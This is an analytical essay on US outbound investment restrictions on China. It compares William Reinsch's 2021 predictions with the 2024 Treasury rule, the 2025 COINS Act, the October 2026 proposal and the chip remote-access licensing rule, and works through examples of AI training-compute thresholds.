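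Gallagher objects to the money, whereas the administration had justified the order by the know-how that investors bring. An index fund doesn't recruit engineers or find customers for the companies whose shares it holds. One can object to American savers financing a blacklisted company, as Scissors did on grounds of consistency, but that is a different justification and would require a much wider rule.

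Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, criticised the order for omitting biotechnology and existing investments. His second point is a good one on the administration's own theory, because an American partner who joined a Chinese company's board in 2020 could go on giving advice, while a new investor offering the same help might face a ban. Forcing existing investors to sell would have closed that gap, but at a much higher cost to them, and the buyer might have been Chinese.

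Some Republicans wanted more restrictions, but Patrick McHenry and Blaine Luetkemeyer, two senior Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee, welcomed the order's narrow scope and urged Congress to build on the "tried and tested sanctions and export controls regimes". Their position was close to Reinsch's in 2021, when he preferred existing tools. Chorzempa also liked the narrow scope and expected only a small effect on investment, but he thought the regime was much more likely to expand than to contract. Rhodium Group also expected the regime to expand and thought officials would use the notifications to decide on further restrictions. This gives some support to Reinsch's prediction that collecting data would lead to blocking deals.

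### Where US allies stood

Everyone in this debate cared how far other countries would join in. At their May 2023 summit in Hiroshima, the leaders of the G7 group of large democracies agreed that measures on outbound investment "could be important" alongside export controls and inbound screening. In June the European Commission said it would examine possible measures and aim to propose an initiative by the end of the year. Benson and Allen noted that EU member states were reluctant to hand screening powers to Brussels. Germany had expressed interest in such measures in its July strategy on China, and the United Kingdom was also considering action.

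A few Asian governments already had rules on outbound investment, though none matched the American plan. According to Hanemann and colleagues, South Korea could block investments abroad by firms holding important technology developed with state research subsidies, and Japan required notification in a small number of industries. CSIS's *The United States Prepares to Screen Outbound Investment* explains that Taiwan barred some high-tech investment in China and capped other investment, at $5 million for individuals.

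American investors supplied only about five percent of foreign investment in China in 2021 and 2022, according to a legal account of the order, *President Biden Issues Executive Order Restricting Outbound Investment in National Security Technologies* (2023). That figure supports the warning about acting alone, but it covers investment of every kind. American investors had a larger presence in Chinese AI, judging by CSET's count of deals.

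## The Treasury rule and the 2025 statute, compared with his predictions

On November 15, 2024, the Treasury published regulations implementing President Biden's August 2023 order. They took effect on January 2, 2025. Reinsch made his predictions in 2021, before the policy existed, so the Treasury rule is the first real chance to check them.

### Who and what the rule covers

The Treasury Department rule applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. It restricts their investments in companies that work on listed semiconductor, quantum or AI technologies and are either headquartered in China or at least half Chinese-owned. An American parent company must take all reasonable steps to keep its foreign subsidiaries out of prohibited deals. An American who works at a foreign fund may not knowingly direct such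 a deal.

The rule covers purchases of shares, loans that convert into shares, joint ventures, new plants, and some stakes in foreign funds that are likely to invest in these companies. It exempts publicly traded shares, index funds, and stakes of up to $2 million that an investor holds as a passive partner in a fund. An investor who gets more than a minority shareholder's standard protections loses those exemptions. That condition fits the government's worry about know-how, but the rule makes no such distinction for shares bought directly in a private start-up, so a fund that only provides money has the same obligations as one that also helps the start-up recruit engineers.

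Americans may not invest in Chinese companies that develop chip-design software, make certain chipmaking tools or manufacture advanced chips. For logic chips, which do a computer's calculations, the ban begins at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, and for flash memory at 128 layers. Americans may invest in companies that design, make or package other chips, but they must report it. The rule prohibits nearly all covered investment in quantum technology.

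An AI developer can fall under the rule because of its system's intended use or the amount of computation used to train it. Americans may not invest in developers of systems intended for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use. They must report investments in developers of systems intended for certain other uses, including cybersecurity and the control of robots. The computing thresholds are 10²³ operations for reporting and 10²⁵ for prohibition, according to a legal summary on LexBlog. For systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the ban starts at 10²⁴. A company that only adapts someone else's model for its own internal, non-commercial use does not count as a developer.

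Investors must report a notifiable deal within 30 days of completing it. If they learn only later that the deal was notifiable, they have 30 days from then. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of twice the deal's value and a fixed sum, which was about $378,000 in 2025. Wilful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also force an investor to give up a prohibited stake.

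### A worked example

Suppose the Beijing start-up with the Californian investor trains a language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The total is therefore:

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

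That is 90 times the reporting threshold and 10 percent below the prohibition threshold. Unless the model is for one of the prohibited uses, the fund may invest but must tell the Treasury. If the start-up had used 17 trillion tokens, the total would have been 1.02 × 10²⁵ and the fund could not have invested, although the two models would probably be about equally capable.

Many modern models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed to train them. DeepSeek released V3, one of the strongest Chinese models of its time, in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the ban threshold that was supposed to identify the most worrying systems.

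### Banning sectors or listing companies

Congress was arguing about whether to restrict investment in whole sectors or in named companies. In November 2023 McCaul and Gregory Meeks, his Democratic counterpart on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a bill that took the sectoral approach, as Biden's order had. McHenry, who chaired the Financial Services Committee, wanted to put sanctions on particular Chinese companies instead. His opposition helped keep the Senate's Outbound Investment Transparency Act out of the final defence bill that December.

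A list of companies is much easier to follow, because an investor only has to look up a name. But a start-up that opened last month will not be on it, and venture funds mostly invest in young companies. A sectoral rule can cover that start-up, but the investor must find out what it is building and how much computing power it has used. Padilla and Cornyn disagreed over a similar choice in 2018.

House and Senate negotiators reached a compromise in December 2024 and put it into a government spending bill. Congressional leaders dropped it within days, after Elon Musk and Donald Trump, then president-elect, attacked the bill as a whole. Trump did not oppose the investment restrictions themselves. On February 21, 2025, he issued a memorandum, the America First Investment Policy, in which he told officials to review Biden's order and consider extending it to biotechnology, hypersonics, aerospace,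 advanced manufacturing and directed energy. He also raised the possibility of restricting investment in publicly traded securities, which the Treasury had exempted.

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act, became law on December 18, 2025, as part of the annual defence bill. Congress kept the Treasury's sectoral approach and added two sectors, hypersonic systems and high-performance computing. It also extended coverage beyond China to Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba, and Venezuela while it remained under the Maduro government. The law firm Covington expected adding these countries to make little practical difference, since sanctions had already reduced American investment there to a minimum.

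Those who preferred lists got a separate sanctions power. The President may, but does not have to, forbid Americans to buy significant amounts of shares or debt in companies that appear on certain government lists or have significant operations in specified Chinese defence or surveillance sectors. Covington thought this largely repeated powers he already had.

The COINS Act gives investors the change they had most wanted, a way to ask the Treasury questions. They can request non-binding advice, either confidentially or as anonymised guidance for everyone. The Treasury is also to publish a database of covered companies, though not a complete one, and to look for unreported deals. A future president who wanted to end the programme would in effect need Congress's approval, as Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* points out.

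### The October 2026 proposal

Congress gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 13, 2027, to issue new regulations. The existing rule stays in force in the meantime, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed a replacement and asked for comments by December 7. As of early December, the proposal is not binding, and the 2025 thresholds still apply to investors.

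The proposal goes a good deal further than the statute required. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) notes that Congress had not named biotechnology among the sectors to cover. The biggest changes are these:

| Sector | Rule in force | October 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Ban, report or neither, depending on use and computing power | Ban on investing in developers of any AI system |
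| Semiconductors | Ban for advanced chips, certain tools and design software; reporting for other chips | Wider ban, including high-bandwidth memory and optical parts for data centres; reporting for older chipmaking equipment |
| Biotechnology | Not covered | Ban covering much drug development, sequencing technology, laboratory automation and brain-computer interfaces |

The Beijing start-up would be off limits whatever the size of its model. So would a much smaller company that trained a model of one billion parameters on ten billion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a thousandth of today's reporting threshold. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to a recognition that AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. DeepSeek's figures suggest that the paper is right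 about benchmarks, but it does not follow that every Chinese company that develops an AI system is dangerous to invest in.

The proposal also combines the two approaches that had divided the House. A deal that would otherwise only need reporting would be prohibited if the company, or one of its affiliates, is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The proposal would cover any company whose management a Chinese person can direct, by contract or otherwise, even if that person owns less than half of it. Rhodium Group thinks this second change is probably a response to the case of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore. The Treasury had struggled to justify its review of an investment in Manus by the American venture firm Benchmark.

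In *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, Wiseman and Tang (2026) quoted Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, who said that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". Singleton's claim is nearly the opposite of Reinsch's premise. It also departs from the Biden administration's argument about know-how, which fits the evidence on Chinese venture funding better. The new ban would apply to investments above $50,000, a sum that seldom buys a board seat, but would not cover stock purchases.

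### How the predictions have held up

In 2021 Reinsch expected companies would have to report deals in advance or risk having to undo them later. The Senate's 2023 measure would have required advance reports, but under the Treasury rule investors report a deal only afterwards, as Gibson Dunn's *Much Ado About Outbound* explains.

Reinsch was therefore wrong about timing but right about the risk of having to undo a deal. The lack of advance review makes that risk harder to manage. Nixon Peabody's *US Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024) notes that investors cannot submit a deal for clearance or get an advisory opinion. An investor who misjudges a Chinese company's technology may find out only after paying for the shares.

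Reinsch also predicted that collecting data would lead to a power to block deals. The government got the power to ban investments, but it did not collect data first, because Biden ordered the bans and the reporting requirements together. Officials also cannot block a deal outside the listed categories. The 2026 proposal looks closer to his prediction, because many AI deals would go from reportable to prohibited after 21 months of reporting. For biotechnology, however, the Treasury went straight to a ban, although Rhodium Group had expected it to require reports first to learn about the risks. The restrictions have grown much as Reinsch feared, but apparently not because of what officials learned from the filings.

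The rule in force does not contain the catch-all clause Reinsch predicted. It has no general category for anything that might threaten national security, and its thresholds are mostly numerical. The closest thing is the duty to report investments in all other chips, which is broad but clear. The proposal is vaguer. Rhodium Group found that most of its biotechnology bans had no technical parameters, and that its definition of an AI system would cover agent software, industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

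The flood of filings that Reinsch expected has not come. The Treasury received approximately 100 notifications in about 21 months, or about five a month, according to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Reinsch had assumed that nervous investors would report harmless deals to be safe, but the Treasury does not offer protection against later action in return for a filing, as CFIUS does. Some investors may also have failed to report deals they should have, since the Treasury has been looking into investments that were potentially prohibited or went unreported. The new advice process could still attract a rush of questions from cautious investors.

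Whether investors held back is much harder to judge. US venture investment in China had already collapsed by 2022, more than two years before the rule took effect. Talk of screening may have contributed from 2021 onwards, alongside Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies and the pandemic. The hundred notifications show that some Americans kept investing after January 2025, but not how many deals investors abandoned, or which of those were harmless and which the government wanted to stop.

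There is better evidence for the mechanism Reinsch described, in which uncertainty makes investors hold back, than for the size of the effect he predicted. Covington wrote in December 2025 that investors' greatest difficulty had been getting answers from the Treasury about what the rule meant. The department had published no new guidance since May, and some of its earlier guidance had caused confusion. But Reinsch forecast less investment everywhere, and large funding rounds for Chinese AI developers in early 2026 do not fit that forecast.

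### Reinsch's later writing on export controls

Reinsch retired from CSIS on March 29, 2026, but still writes his column and appears on *The Trade Guys*. His view of the Treasury rule, the COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal is not on record. His recent work has been about tariffs, trade agreements and export controls. In October 2025, he and Altynay Junusova published a report about controls on chip-design software. The title listed by CSIS describes semiconductor export controls as a "double-edged sword".

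Reinsch explained his doubts about export controls in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column he wrote alone after the government restricted exports of Anthropic's most advanced AI models in 2026. If controls are too loose, adversaries get technology with military uses. If they are too strict, American companies lose the sales that pay for their next products, and foreign buyers turn to other suppliers or develop their own. He listed cases where he thought this had happened, including night vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption.

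Reinsch argued that those who want strict controls underestimate the harm to American industry, while those who want to sell American technology everywhere ignore how much of it will end up in China and Russia. Such leakage mattered less, in his view, when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it, but in AI it "can make a lot of difference". He saw no good solution: "Over-controlling does not work; under-controlling does not work". He preferred that the United States speed up its own progress rather than hold back its competitor.

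In 2021, Reinsch objected to investment screening because export controls already dealt with the transfer of technology. He now thinks some technology will get through whatever the government does, which complicates that argument. Supporters of screening could cite this leakage as a reason for a second barrier, but screening could still be redundant, since a second review of the same transfer might miss the same things. The column is about exports, and Reinsch did not say whether his doubts changed his view of investment.

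### Closing the remote access gap

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could often rent time on them in a data centre outside China. The Commerce Department did not treat cloud computing services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to give the department authority over remote access.

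On November 19, the department began requiring licences for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might divert them, but it excluded qualifying American companies.

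Reinsch had favoured this general kind of solution years earlier. In *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*, a commentary on the October 2022 chip controls, he and Putnam compared ways to deal with cloud services and concluded that restricting particular users was the most practical, because the government could do it with existing export control mechanisms. They also expected people to find more gaps. Reinsch discussed the new rule on his podcast on November 23, 2026, and published a column called "Loopholes Are for Exporters, Not Just Taxpayers" the next day, but neither title shows whether he approved of the rule.

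The rule supports his side of the argument. The government restricted computing power, which matters a great deal to AI developers, without regulating anyone's investments. Restricting investment would not have worked, because a Chinese company can rent chips without having any American shareholders. But the rule was slow to arrive, coming more than four years after the October 2022 controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". The licensing office could close the gap because it had chips to license, but it has no equivalent way to regulate the Californian partner who sits on the start-up's board and recruits its head of engineering.
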